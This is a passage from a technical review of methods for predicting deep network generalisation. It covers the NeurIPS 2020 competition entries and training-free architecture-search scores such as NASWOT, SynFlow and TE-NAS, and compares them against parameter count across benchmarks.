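*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) sets out the competition's rules. Each entry was a program that took one trained network and its training images and returned a number, which was meant to be larger for networks with larger generalisation gaps. The program had about five minutes per network on a GPU and received no information about the optimiser or dropout. The organisers hoped a good score would let architecture searches do without validation data, especially where data is scarce.

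The eight tasks, whose numbering skips Task 3, contained 550 networks in total. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (Mouton, 2024) lists the number of networks and the range of test accuracy for each task.

| Task | Entrants' access | Dataset | Networks | Architectural features that varied | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | CIFAR-10 | 96 | Depth, width, number of dense layers | 67–86% |
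| 2 | Full | SVHN | 54 | Depth | 70–95% |
| 4 | Scores only | CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 96 | Depth, size, order of wide and narrow layers | 54–68% |
| 5 | Scores only | CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 64 | As in Task 4 | 25–67% |
| 6 | Hidden | Oxford Flowers | 96 | Depth, width | 58–74% |
| 7 | Hidden | Oxford Pets | 48 | Depth, shape of the dense layers | 45–52% |
| 8 | Hidden | FashionMNIST | 64 | Depth, width | 90–94% |
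| 9 | Hidden | CIFAR-10, with augmentation | 32 | Depth, width | 84–93% |

Only the four hidden tasks counted towards the final ranking. All the networks reached at least 99% training accuracy, so ranking them by generalisation gap was practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

Most of the variation within a task came from training settings such as dropout, weight decay and batch size. According to the published settings, no task has more than eight architectures, and the 32 networks in Task 9 use only four. All the networks are simple chains of layers, so the competition did not test whether a score can compare networks whose layers are connected in different ways.

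The organisers scored each entry by its conditional mutual information (the K described earlier), multiplied by 100 and averaged over the tasks. An entry therefore earned credit only for information that the known settings did not provide.

### Results and baselines

In *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, the winners, Natekar and Sharma (2020), compared their scores with older ones on the two public tasks.

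| Score | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Product of spectral norms, with margin | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Product of Frobenius norms, with margin | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| Sharpness | 1.8 | 15.9 |
| Clusters × mixup (the winning score) | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| Margins on blended images | 1.1 | 47.3 |
| Margins on altered images | 5.7 | 44.6 |

The winning measure scored twice as high as sharpness on Task 2 but no better than the VC dimension on Task 1. It averaged 22.9 on the hidden tasks, for which Natekar and Sharma give no baselines.

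The runners-up, Aithal, Kashyap and Subramanyam (2021), flipped, cropped, recoloured or partly erased training images and penalised a network whenever its prediction changed (*Robustness to Augmentations as a Generalization Metric*). The penalties were largest for mild alterations such as flips. Their three final submissions, which used different penalties, had public scores of 33.7 to 41.8 but hidden scores of 9.2 to 10.6.

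Citing the organisers' own review, Mouton attributes this fall partly to the fact that an alteration may suit one dataset and not another. The organisers had also trained some networks on altered images, but only in the hidden tasks. Some hidden tasks also had many more classes, which forced the third-placed team to compute a less reliable version of its score, according to *Ranking Deep Learning Generalization using Label Variation in Latent Geometry Graphs* (2020).

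Mouton puts the fall on the hidden tasks at 76% for the runners-up and 41% for the winners, Natekar and Sharma, but the 41% seems to compare two different scores. The winners' best average on Tasks 4 and 5 was 38.9, from margins on blended images, and that score fell by 64% on the hidden tasks, to 13.9. The score that won had averaged 23.9 on Tasks 4 and 5, so it hardly fell. Choosing between the two by their results on Tasks 4 and 5 would have favoured the one that did worse on the hidden tasks.

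### The winning score

The winning score multiplies two numbers. One is the Davies–Bouldin index, which measures how tightly a layer's outputs cluster by class:

1. Run a batch of training images through the network and record one layer's outputs, pooled to make them smaller.
2. For each class i, find the centre of its outputs and their typical distance from it, S_i.
3. For each pair of classes, compute (S_i + S_j)/M_ij, where M_ij is the distance between the two centres.
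4. Take each class's largest ratio and average over the classes.

Suppose cats and dogs each have a spread of 2 and ships have a spread of 1. The centres of cats and dogs are 4 apart, and both are 10 from the centre of ships. The ratio is (2 + 2)/4 = 1 for cats and dogs, and (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3 for the other two pairs. The index averages each class's largest ratio, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.77. Lower values mean tighter, better separated classes. Multiplying all the outputs by 10 doesn't change the index, which helps when comparing layers whose outputs differ in scale.

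Natekar and Sharma found that averaging each class's ratios usually worked better than taking the largest. The choice of layer mattered more. The index alone scored 25.2 on Task 1 with the third-from-last layer but only 1.8 with the first. They still used the first layer in the general version because it is easier to compare across unknown architectures.

The other number comes from mixup, originally a training method that blends pairs of examples. Natekar and Sharma averaged two training images of the same class, pixel by pixel, and measured how often the network misclassified the result. They avoided blending different classes because a network that never trained on such blends may do badly on them even if it generalises well. An index of 0.77 and an error rate of 20% on the blends would give a final score of 0.154. Lower scores are better.

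### Blending by degrees

Two networks may do equally well on half-and-half blends but differ on weaker ones. Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, therefore measured accuracy at many strengths of blending. Let A(t) be the accuracy at strength t, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and let C(t) be the area under this curve up to t. For an ideal network that blending never affects, C(t) = t. Their main score, modelled on the Gini coefficient of income inequality, is

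Gi-score = (area between the lines C(t) = t and the network's C(t)) / (area under C(t) = t)

Suppose one network's accuracy falls steadily from 100% to 40%, while another's stays at 100% until halfway and then falls steadily to 40%. Both have an error of 60% on the winning team's mixup test, but their Gi-scores are 0.20 and 0.05, so the second network looks better.

The best Gi-score averaged 21.4 over all eight tasks when used alone, the same as the winning entry. Combining it with the original mixup error raised the average to 23.6. However, some of the many combinations Schiff and colleagues tried were very erratic. One scored 24.8 on Task 1, where most others were near zero, but only 1.6 on Task 4.

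### Generated images

Zhang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *On Predicting Generalization using GANs*, replaced the test set with synthetic images. The images came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. They trained the GAN on the same training set as the classifiers, and it could produce images of any requested class. They used each classifier's accuracy on these images as the prediction of its test accuracy. For the competition's networks, they subtracted this predicted accuracy from the training accuracy to predict the generalisation gap.

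The GAN-based measure gave by far the highest scores on several tasks, including 62.6 on Task 1. The paper's comparison understates the lead on that task, because the 25.2 it lists for the winners is the result of the specially tuned cluster index. The results exclude Tasks 6 and 7, where small training sets and uneven classes made the GAN hard to train.

Their other experiment is more relevant to architecture search. They trained classifiers from several families, including VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet, with various learning rates and weight decays. Kendall's tau between accuracy on synthetic images and accuracy on the real test set was 0.851 on CIFAR-10 and 0.803 on Tiny ImageNet, which means that about 93% and 90% of classifier pairs, respectively, were ranked in the right order.

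It is surprising that this works, since GANs often reproduce only part of the variety in their training data. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues found that, in the features of well-trained classifiers, the generated images were closer to the test images than to the training images. They have no full theory of why this happens.

### Constrained input margins

An input margin is the smallest change to an image that makes a network switch its answer, whereas the margins discussed earlier compare the network's outputs. Ordinary input margins predict generalisation badly, perhaps because the smallest such change is often a faint pattern that would never occur in a real photo. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) therefore allowed only changes along the few directions in which the training images vary most (their top principal components). They used three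 to eight directions, although most of the images have 3,072 pixel values.

For an image x of class i and a rival class j, the margin is approximately

d(x) = (f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖P(∇f_i(x) − ∇f_j(x))‖

where f_i and f_j are the outputs for the two classes, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and P keeps only the permitted directions. The method takes a small step towards the nearest rival class, recalculates and repeats until it reaches the boundary. The score is the average distance over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

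Restricting which pixels may change can reverse the ranking of two networks by margin. Suppose both networks have an output difference of 10 on a two-pixel image, with gradient differences of (3, 4) and (1, 7). Their ordinary margins are 10/5 = 2 and 10/7.07 = 1.4, so the first network ranks higher. If only the first pixel may change, the margins are 10/3 = 3.3 and 10/1 = 10, so the second ranks higher.

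Across the eight tasks, the average tau between margin and test accuracy rose from 0.24 for ordinary margins to 0.66 for constrained ones. But in Task 1, networks with two and six convolutional layers followed separate trends, so the same constrained margin corresponded to different accuracies depending on depth. Five of the eight tasks showed this problem to some extent. It is a serious weakness for architecture search, where depth is often one of the main choices.

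### A later comparison

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, compared the leading scores with a new one. They took three training images of the same class, drew a plane through them in the space of possible images and classified 2,500 points on it. Their best version, listed below as "foreign area", measures how much of the plane the network assigns to other classes. The response curves below are the version combined with mixup.

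| Task | Clusters × mixup | Response curves | Generated images | Constrained margins | Foreign area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.6 | 39.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 38.1 | 34.7 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 33.8 | 52.8 | 21.4 | 29.5 |
| 5 | 15.9 | 20.3 | 53.6 | 4.9 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 44.0 | 40.1 | – | 30.8 | 40.1 |
| 7 | 12.6 | 13.2 | – | 13.3 | 16.5 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 30.3 | 13.5 | 10.0 |
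| 9 | 25.9 | 33.2 | 33.5 | 51.5 | 37.2 |
| Average of 6–9 | 22.9 | 24.2 | – | 27.3 | 25.9 |

Constrained margins have the highest average on the formerly hidden tasks, but without Task 9 they have the lowest average of the four scores with complete results. Each score also varies far more between tasks than the averages differ from one another, so the order of the averages means little.

The newer results also had an advantage over the original entries because the organisers had since released all the networks. Mouton criticises the papers on response curves and generated images for not keeping the two groups of tasks apart, so it is unclear whether those methods were tuned on the hidden tasks. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel say they developed constrained margins on Tasks 1 to 5 only.

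### Knowledge about images

A weight norm can be calculated in the same way whatever the data represents, whereas mixup requires the average of two examples of a class to be a plausible example of that class. This is roughly true of small photos, but blood types in a table of patients can't be meaningfully averaged, and neither can sentences. A researcher could blend the network's internal features instead, but in Schiff and colleagues' comparison this scored an average of only 3.3 over the eight tasks, against 17.5 for blending the images themselves.

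Simple alterations also rest on assumptions, such as that a mirrored image keeps its label. This is true of a photo of a cat but not of most digits. The runners-up heavily penalised sensitivity to flips, and Zhang, Gupta and colleagues report that they scored 52.6 on the photos in Task 1 and 20.6 on the house numbers in Task 2. The tasks differ in other ways, so flipping may not explain the lower score.

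This extra knowledge probably explains part of why these scores beat norms, but it isn't enough by itself. When Natekar and Sharma measured the loss on altered images, they got 1.5 and 6.6 on the public tasks, about the same as the norms. Measuring margins on such images worked much better on Task 2.

Constrained margins should be easier to apply to other kinds of data, since principal components can be computed for any numerical data. Using them still means assuming that the directions with the most variation matter most for the classes. In a medical table, a rare but decisive test result might vary very little. All the competition's tasks used images, and Schiff and colleagues leave language models and time series to future work.

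### A complexity score or a substitute test set?

Accuracy on generated images fits the usual definition of a complexity score, because it depends only on the trained network and the training data. Mouton doubts that it should be called one, since it doesn't connect generalisation to any property of the network. The objection is fair if the goal is to explain generalisation. Much the same objection applies to mixup error, which is also an error rate on artificial examples.

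A substitute test set is acceptable for choosing an architecture if it works. It has an advantage over scores that predict the generalisation gap because it estimates test accuracy directly, so it should also identify underfitted networks.

More importantly, the method may not fully avoid held-out data. Zhang, Gupta and colleagues did not tune their GAN, but they suggest that its default settings may work well because of earlier engineering on datasets like CIFAR-10. Someone with an unusual dataset would have to find good settings without that help. The method was also hardest to use on Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets, which have 2,040 and 3,680 training images. Setting aside examples for validation does the most harm on small datasets like these.

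### Use in architecture search

These studies all ranked already-trained networks, and none ran an architecture search. The GAN experiment with several families of classifier comes closest, but it reports how well the score ranked the whole pool, not the test accuracy of the top-scoring network. It also doesn't compare the score with validation accuracy or the number of weights.

The competition can't provide the missing comparison with network size, because its scoring gives almost no credit to a rule such as "choose the largest network", even if that rule picks the best network.

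Like other scores computed after training, these scores would do little to reduce the computation an architecture search needs. However, a single GAN can be used for every candidate, and constrained margins take only one or two minutes to compute per network.

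## Scores computed before training

Scoring an untrained network avoids nearly all the computation normally needed to evaluate an architecture. Yang and colleagues timed NASWOT, a popular score of this kind, at about 23 milliseconds per architecture. At that speed, one GPU can score all 15,625 cells in NAS-Bench-201 in about six minutes. Training them all on CIFAR-10 would take the same GPU about 15 months.

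An untrained network has random weights and classifies images no better than chance, but its architecture is already fixed. Passing a few images through it shows whether the architecture keeps different images distinct. Computing gradients shows how strongly each weight affects the output, which gives some idea of how easily the network will train. These checks can expose architectures that are likely to train badly. They can't show which features a network will learn, and most ignore the labels, so they contain no information about how hard the task is.

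### The neural tangent kernel

Several of these scores use the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Let f(x) be a network's output for input x, and let ∇f(x) be its gradient, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. The kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on x′ changes the output for x. For a batch of m inputs, its values form an m × m matrix.

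*NASI* (2021) uses the neural tangent kernel to score architectures. The kernel changes during training in a real network, but the paper notes that it stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, the initial kernel determines the whole course of training. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors and the learning rate is η, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along the kernel's i-th eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_i, where λ_i is the eigenvalue.

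Suppose two architectures have these kernels for the same two images:

Θ_A = [1 0; 0 1] and Θ_B = [1 0.8; 0.8 1]

Both eigenvalues of Θ_A are 1, so one step with η = 1 removes all the error. Θ_B has eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2. With η = 1/1.8, one step removes the error the two images have in common, but the error in the difference between them shrinks by only a ninth per step and takes 40 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. The second architecture is slow to learn to distinguish the images because it treats them as similar.

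The condition number κ = λ_max/λ_min summarises this problem. It is 1 for the first architecture and 9 for the second. A large value means some distinctions will take a long time to learn.

### NASWOT and overlapping activation patterns

Joe Mellor and colleagues introduced NASWOT in *Neural Architecture Search without Training* (2020). The score uses only the pattern of active and inactive ReLU units. Each input gets a binary code, with a 1 for every unit that passes its value on and a 0 for every unit that outputs zero. Two inputs with the same code lie in the same linear region, where the network acts as a single linear function. Mellor and colleagues argue that such inputs are particularly hard to separate.

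For N units and inputs with codes c_1, …, c_n, the score is

K_ij = N − (number of places where c_i and c_j differ)

NASWOT = log |det K|

Here are two made-up networks with four units each, and their codes for the inputs 1, 2 and 3.

| Network | Values before the ReLU | Code for x = 1 | Code for x = 2 | Code for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x − 1.5, x − 2.5, 1.5 − x, 2.5 − x | 0011 | 1001 | 1100 |
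| B | x − 1.5, x − 2.5, x, 4 − x | 0011 | 1011 | 1111 |

In network A, the first and second codes differ in two places, the second and third in two, and the first and third in all four. In network B the differences are one, one and two. This gives

K_A = [4 2 0; 2 4 2; 0 2 4], with determinant 32

K_B = [4 3 2; 3 4 3; 2 3 4], with determinant 12

The scores are log 32 = 3.47 and log 12 = 2.48, so NASWOT ranks A higher because its codes overlap less. If two inputs had identical codes, K would have two identical rows, so its determinant would be zero and the score would be minus infinity.

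The score also depends on the number of units. Duplicating every unit in B doubles each entry of K and multiplies the determinant by 8, which raises the score to log 96 = 4.56. B now scores higher than A, although the extra units do not help separate the inputs. With a batch of n images, duplicating every unit always adds n × log 2 to the score.

Mellor and colleagues found that different batches of images gave reasonably similar rankings, and that replacing the images with random noise had little effect on the general trend. They concluded that the score captures a property of the architecture rather than the data. When they trained ten good networks from NAS-Bench-201, the scores rose at first but soon levelled off, and their order stayed about the same.

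### TE-NAS and the sum of two ranks

TE-NAS, the method in *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours*, combines the kernel's condition number, which reflects how easily a network trains, with the number of linear regions, which reflects how complex a function it can represent. It estimates the number of regions by counting distinct activation patterns and averages over several random sets of starting weights. Both networks in the NASWOT example have three distinct patterns, so this count can't distinguish them.

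On NAS-Bench-201, Kendall's tau with test accuracy was −0.42 for κ and 0.5 for the number of regions, so each score ordered between 70% and 75% of pairs of architectures correctly. Both scores favour 3 × 3 convolutions, but κ also favours skip connections, while the region count favours 1 × 1 convolutions.

The two numbers have very different scales, and their ranges are unknown before the search, so TE-NAS adds ranks instead:

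TE-NAS score = (rank by κ, lowest first) + (rank by number of regions, highest first)

A lower rank sum is better, but ranks ignore the size of the differences. Suppose three architectures have condition numbers of 30, 40 and 500 and region counts of 200, 900 and 950. Each has a rank sum of 4, although the second is close to the best on both measures and the others are each very poor on one.

To avoid scoring every cell, TE-NAS starts with a supernet that contains all the operations and repeatedly removes the least useful one from each connection. In NAS-Bench-201, it considers 5 × 6 = 30 operations instead of 15,625 cells.

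### SynFlow

Hidenori Tanaka and colleagues developed SynFlow in 2020 to decide which weights to prune, or remove, from an untrained network. To score an architecture, a researcher replaces every weight with its absolute value, passes in an input made entirely of ones and adds up the outputs to get R. The score is

SynFlow = Σ w × ∂R/∂w

where the sum runs over all the (now positive) weights.

The discussion of path norms used the small network f(x₁, x₂) = 3 × max(0, 2x₁) − 4 × max(0, x₂). With its weights made positive and an input of (1, 1), R is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. The weights 2 and 3 each contribute 6 to the SynFlow score because they lie on the path whose value is 6, and the weights 1 and 4 each contribute 4, so the score is 20. In any simple chain of L layers without bias terms, each path uses one weight per layer, so SynFlow equals L × R.

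SynFlow is therefore closely related to the path norm, but uses absolute values instead of squares. Searches using SynFlow favour high scores, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' study, trained networks with small path norms tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. Favouring high scores before training is compatible with that result because an untrained network's weights reflect only its layout and initialisation. In a fully connected network with the usual starting weights, doubling the width of one hidden layer multiplies R by about 1.4, so a high score largely indicates a large network. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that found SynFlow to be essentially a smooth parameter counter.

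### A generalisation bound from the kernel

Shu, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying and Boosting Gradient-Based Training-Free Neural Architecture Search*, tried to explain why scores based on gradients work. They considered four, where w₀ are the starting weights, H is the Hessian for one example and averages run over a batch of m examples:

M_Grad = length of the average loss gradient

M_SNIP = |average of w₀ · (loss gradient)|

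M_GraSP = |average of w₀ · (H × loss gradient)|

M_Trace = √(trace(Θ)/m)

They proved that the first three are each at most a constant times M_Trace, with high probability. An upper limit alone doesn't imply a correlation, but in their experiments all four were in fact highly correlated. Their main theorem states that for a sufficiently wide network trained with a small enough learning rate,

test loss ≤ training loss + O(κ/M)

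where M is any of the four scores. The O hides a constant that the theorem does not specify, so the bound can rank architectures but can't guarantee a particular error.

If every architecture fits the training data perfectly and none has a very large κ, the bound reduces to O(1/M), and a search should maximise M. For CIFAR-10, Spearman's rho between the O(1/M) bound and test error was 0.54 to 0.64 on NAS-Bench-201, depending on the score. On NAS-Bench-101 it was −0.21 to −0.45, so a search that followed the bound there would have tended to select worse networks.

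Shu and colleagues then allowed for architectures that fit the data imperfectly. Their practical version is to minimise

κ/M + μ(M² − ν)²

The second term penalises values of M² far from ν. This raised rho to between 0.69 and 0.75 on NAS-Bench-201 and between 0.33 and 0.46 on NAS-Bench-101. But μ and ν were chosen by Bayesian optimisation with hundreds of trials, as in the paper's search algorithm. Each trial trains the architecture that the current constants favour and measures its validation performance, so the better correlations can't be credited to an untrained network alone.

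They also argue that the theory favours wide, shallow cells, as training-based searches do, because such cells have a lower κ. This argument holds only when the cells have similar values of M. In the DARTS space, the widest cell had an average κ of 141 and an M_Trace of 27, and the deepest had 209 and 131. The ratio κ/M is therefore about 5.2 for the widest and 1.6 for the deepest. It is between 2.7 and 4.1 for five cells found by training-based searches, so ranking by the first term alone would have put the deepest cell ahead of all five.

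### Images, labels or neither

| Score | Training images | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| NASWOT | A small batch, though random noise gives a similar trend | No |
| TE-NAS | A small batch | No |
| M_Grad, M_SNIP, M_GraSP | A small batch | Yes |
| M_Trace | A small batch, though NASI uses a version that needs no real data | No |
| SynFlow | No | No |
| Parameter count | No | No |

If every CIFAR-10 training label were replaced with a random one, a network that fit these labels would be wrong on about 90% of new images, but its NASWOT, TE-NAS and SynFlow scores would not change. These scores rank architectures and don't measure how well a network generalises on a given task. Of the four main proposals, only the bound of Shu and colleagues was derived as a limit on the generalisation gap, so it is the only generalisation measure in a strict sense. However, when M is M_Trace, the part of the bound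 that represents the gap is the same for correct and random labels.

Chen, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Accelerating Neural Architecture Search with Training-Free and Theory-Grounded Metrics*, extended TE-NAS with a score that does use labels. They use the kernel to predict the outputs for new images from the labels y of a training batch:

predictions = Θ(new, training) × Θ(training, training)⁻¹ × y

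One score is the error, on new images, of the predictions that an infinitely wide version of the network would make after training to convergence. This error correlated more strongly with test accuracy than with training accuracy, whereas the number of linear regions correlated more strongly with training accuracy. However, measuring the error requires labels for the new images too, so the score is in effect a small validation test of an idealised network and still needs held-out data.

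### Doubts about the kernel

The theory behind these scores assumes that the starting kernel describes the whole of training. Mok, Na and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Demystifying the Neural Tangent Kernel From a Practical Perspective* by following the kernel as networks trained. They concluded that modern architectures behave too non-linearly for a kernel computed at the start to predict their accuracy reliably, even though they calculated each older score with whichever batch normalisation setting gave the higher correlation.

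Mok and colleagues propose an alternative, label-gradient alignment, which is the correlation between the entries of the neural tangent kernel and those of a matrix that records which examples share a label. It is high when a training step on one cat image changes the output for other cats more than for ships. The score requires some training, and they report a meaningful correlation with final accuracy after a few epochs, when early validation accuracy and the sum of training losses are also available.

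The problem extends beyond architecture search. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested predictions from kernel theory about optimisation, uncertainty and learning several tasks in sequence, and found that they did not hold for practical architectures of realistic width.

One defence is that a search doesn't need an accurate kernel. According to the survey *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022), the condition number mainly serves to discard very poor architectures, and any measure that correlates positively with performance is good enough for that. This is reasonable for a first filter, but parameter count also correlates positively with performance in most search spaces and needs no theory.

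### Thirteen scores on 28 tasks

In *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero*, Krishnakumar, White and colleagues (2022) compared 13 kinds of score on 28 combinations of search space and task. The tasks included image classification, predicting the layout of a room and reconstructing images. The team computed about 1.5 million scores, averaging 2.6 seconds each on ordinary processors.

NASWOT and FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations a network performs on one input, had the highest correlations with validation accuracy overall. SNIP and GraSP did well on NAS-Bench-201, but elsewhere they did worse on average than FLOPs and parameter count. On some tasks, such as room layout, every score tested did badly. Nearly every score worked on NAS-Bench-201, an unusually easy benchmark, so a new score tested only there will look better than it should.

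Many of the scores turned out to track size. The table gives their Pearson correlation with parameter count.

| Score | NAS-Bench-101 | DARTS space |
|---|---|---|
| NASWOT | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Zen-score | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| SynFlow | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gradient norm | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Validation accuracy | 0.09 | 0.47 |

In the DARTS space, NASWOT and the Zen-score (another score that needs no training data) provide little information beyond the number of weights. Both also track network size much more closely than accuracy does.

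Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to remove such biases by dividing each score by b + C, where b is the biased quantity and C is a constant. For SynFlow on CIFAR-100, b was the number of active operations in the cell, and the correction raised the Pearson correlation with accuracy from 0.68 to 0.71. For NASWOT in the DARTS space, b was the excess of convolutions over pooling operations, and removing all of that bias lowered the correlation from 0.49 to 0.03. Dividing is a crude correction and may also remove useful information, but the result suggests that NASWOT scores had mostly reflected the prevalence of convolutions.

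The scores were more useful in combination. A model fitted to 100 trained architectures from NAS-Bench-201 predicted the accuracy of other architectures with a Spearman correlation of 0.640 when it used only their layout, 0.907 when it used only the 13 scores, and 0.908 when it used both. Fitting the model requires the validation accuracy of those 100 architectures.

### The 2026 re-run

Researchers often test their scores on different samples of architectures, which makes published correlations hard to compare. Yang and colleagues therefore recomputed most of them under one protocol, using all 15,625 architectures in NAS-Bench-201. The table gives Spearman's rho between each score and test accuracy. The last three columns are averages over the datasets or tasks in each search space. Some of the values for TransNAS-Bench-101, a benchmark with several visual tasks, come from Krishnakumar and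 colleagues.

| Score | NAS-Bench-201, CIFAR-10 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | NATS-Bench size space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.753 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| FLOPs | 0.753 | 0.397 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| SynFlow | 0.769 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| NASWOT | 0.742 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| TE-NAS | 0.735 | 0.296 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| ZiCo | 0.783 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| MeCo | 0.915 | 0.595 | 0.55 | −0.891 |
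| AZ-NAS | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |
| Equal-weight combination | 0.938 | 0.664 | 0.750 | 0.747 |

TE-NAS and NASWOT were both worse than the parameter count in every column, although NASWOT did slightly better than the parameter count on the other two datasets in NAS-Bench-201. Newer scores have made progress in search spaces where the wiring varies. AZ-NAS combines four measures, including how easily a network trains and how complex its features are. It beat the parameter count by 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and by 0.28 on NAS-Bench-101.

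Yang and colleagues conclude that no single score robustly beats the parameter count across both kinds of space. ZiCo, which compares the size of a network's gradients with how much they vary, may be an exception. It beat the parameter count in all four columns of their table, though by only 0.017 in the size space.

MeCo is a score based on correlations between a network's internal features. Yang and colleagues list its size-space result as 0.891, but they note that this is an absolute value and that the true correlation is negative. A user who picked the highest-scoring architecture would therefore have tended to choose one of the worst, and could not have detected the mistake from the untrained network.

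The equal-weight combination is the first stage of CoRA-NAS, their own method. It uses five scores: the parameter count, SynFlow, two of the measures from AZ-NAS, and jacov, a relative of NASWOT. For an architecture a among N candidates,

combined score = Σ log(rank_i(a)/N)

where the best architecture on score i has rank N. The logarithm penalises a very low rank on any one score. With two scores, an architecture halfway up both rankings gets 2 × log 0.5 = −1.39, while one that ranks above 90% of candidates on the first and 10% on the second gets about −2.41.

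Before combining the scores, the method drops any score whose correlation with the average of the others is below −0.3. This happened only on NAS-Bench-101, where dropping jacov raised rho from 0.628 to 0.664. The check doesn't use accuracies, but it assumes that most of the scores are right.

The combination does not use the accuracies of trained networks when it runs, but Yang and colleagues chose equal weights after comparing several designs on benchmarks where they knew those accuracies. Its result of 0.938 may therefore be somewhat better than a user should expect in a new search space.

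More scores appeared in 2026, including those in *InTrain*, which concerns trainability, and *Zero-Shot Neural Network Evaluation with Sample-Wise Activation Patterns*. The re-run includes neither, but it includes SWAP, an earlier score based on sample-wise activation patterns. SWAP's published correlation on NAS-Bench-101 was 0.77, but Yang and colleagues could reproduce only 0.40, nearly the same as the parameter count's 0.397. Published results for a new score are therefore weak evidence until someone compares it with the parameter count under the same protocol, in search spaces where architectures vary in size as well as wiring.

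### Capacity and structure

Yang and colleagues divide the scores into two groups. Capacity scores, such as parameter count and SynFlow, mostly measure a network's size. Structure scores, such as NASWOT and TE-NAS, are meant to measure how well the network's connections use that size.

Capacity scores are of limited use in a topology space because many different cells have the same capacity. In NAS-Bench-201, a cell's parameter count depends only on how many of its six connections are 3 × 3 convolutions and how many are 1 × 1 convolutions, so the 15,625 cells have only 28 different parameter counts. For example, 540 cells have exactly three 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions. Some of them pass information through all three convolutions and others have connections that lead nowhere, but they all have the same parameter count. Parameter count still ranks cells fairly well overall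 because cells with few convolutions tend to perform poorly.

Networks in the size space differ only in width, so a measure of wiring quality has little to distinguish them by, and noise from the random starting weights can strongly affect the ranking. A direct measure of size does well there because wider networks tend to be more accurate.

The choice of size measure also matters, as FLOPs had a correlation of only 0.512 in the size space, against 0.824 for the parameter count. Early layers process larger feature maps than later ones, so an extra channel there adds many more operations for the same number of weights. NASWOT depends on early layers in a similar way because each position in a feature map has its own ReLU units. This may explain why its correlation, 0.488, was close to that of FLOPs.

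The opposite failures are less symmetrical than Yang and colleagues suggest. Capacity scores clearly perform best in the size space, but in the topology spaces only newer scores or combinations have a clear advantage, and NASWOT and TE-NAS do not.

Combining capacity and structure scores with equal weights doesn't solve the problem either, because uninformative scores count as much as informative ones. In the size space, removing the trainability measure raised the combination's correlation from 0.747 to 0.807, still below that of the parameter count alone. Adding the method's second stage, the correction from early validation curves, raised the correlation to 0.894.

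The same dilution occurred in the DARTS space, even though its architectures differ in wiring. Yang and colleagues compared the scores there with accuracies predicted by a model, because the space has too many architectures to train them all. The correlation was 0.508 for parameter count, 0.477 for AZ-NAS and 0.470 for the combination. One ingredient of the combination, the AZ-NAS measure of feature complexity, reached 0.578 alone, but a user without trained architectures could not have known which ingredient to trust.

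### Transformers and language models

Most of these scores were designed for convolutional networks with ReLU units, and some don't work at all on other architectures. For example, SynFlow gives no finite value for a vision transformer's attention blocks, which let each part of an image use information from every other part.

Yang and colleagues tested several scores on 200 small vision transformers from ViT-Bench-101. The benchmark has seven targets, some of which use distillation, where a network also learns from the outputs of another trained network. The table again gives Spearman's rho, for three of the targets and averaged over all seven.

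| Score | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with distillation | ImageNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0.472 | 0.619 | 0.225 | 0.445 |
| jacov | 0.434 | 0.545 | 0.217 | 0.417 |
| L-SWAG | 0.451 | 0.371 | 0.219 | 0.395 |
| Equal-weight combination | 0.328 | 0.889 | 0.002 | 0.365 |
| AZ-NAS | 0.142 | 0.755 | 0.003 | 0.222 |

The parameter count had the highest average of these five and came first on four of the seven targets. It beat L-SWAG, which was designed for vision transformers and uses labels, even though Yang and colleagues ran L-SWAG with its most favourable choice of layers. The combination did very well on one target but had no useful correlation on ImageNet. The transformers' accuracies differed by no more than about two percentage points, which makes them hard to rank by any method.

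Zhou and Zhu tested scores based on the neural tangent kernel on vision transformers in *When Training-Free NAS Meets Vision Transformer*, and found that they also failed there. They argue that the kernel mainly reflects how well a network learns low-frequency signals, such as smooth changes in brightness, and doesn't capture its ability to learn high-frequency ones, such as fine texture.

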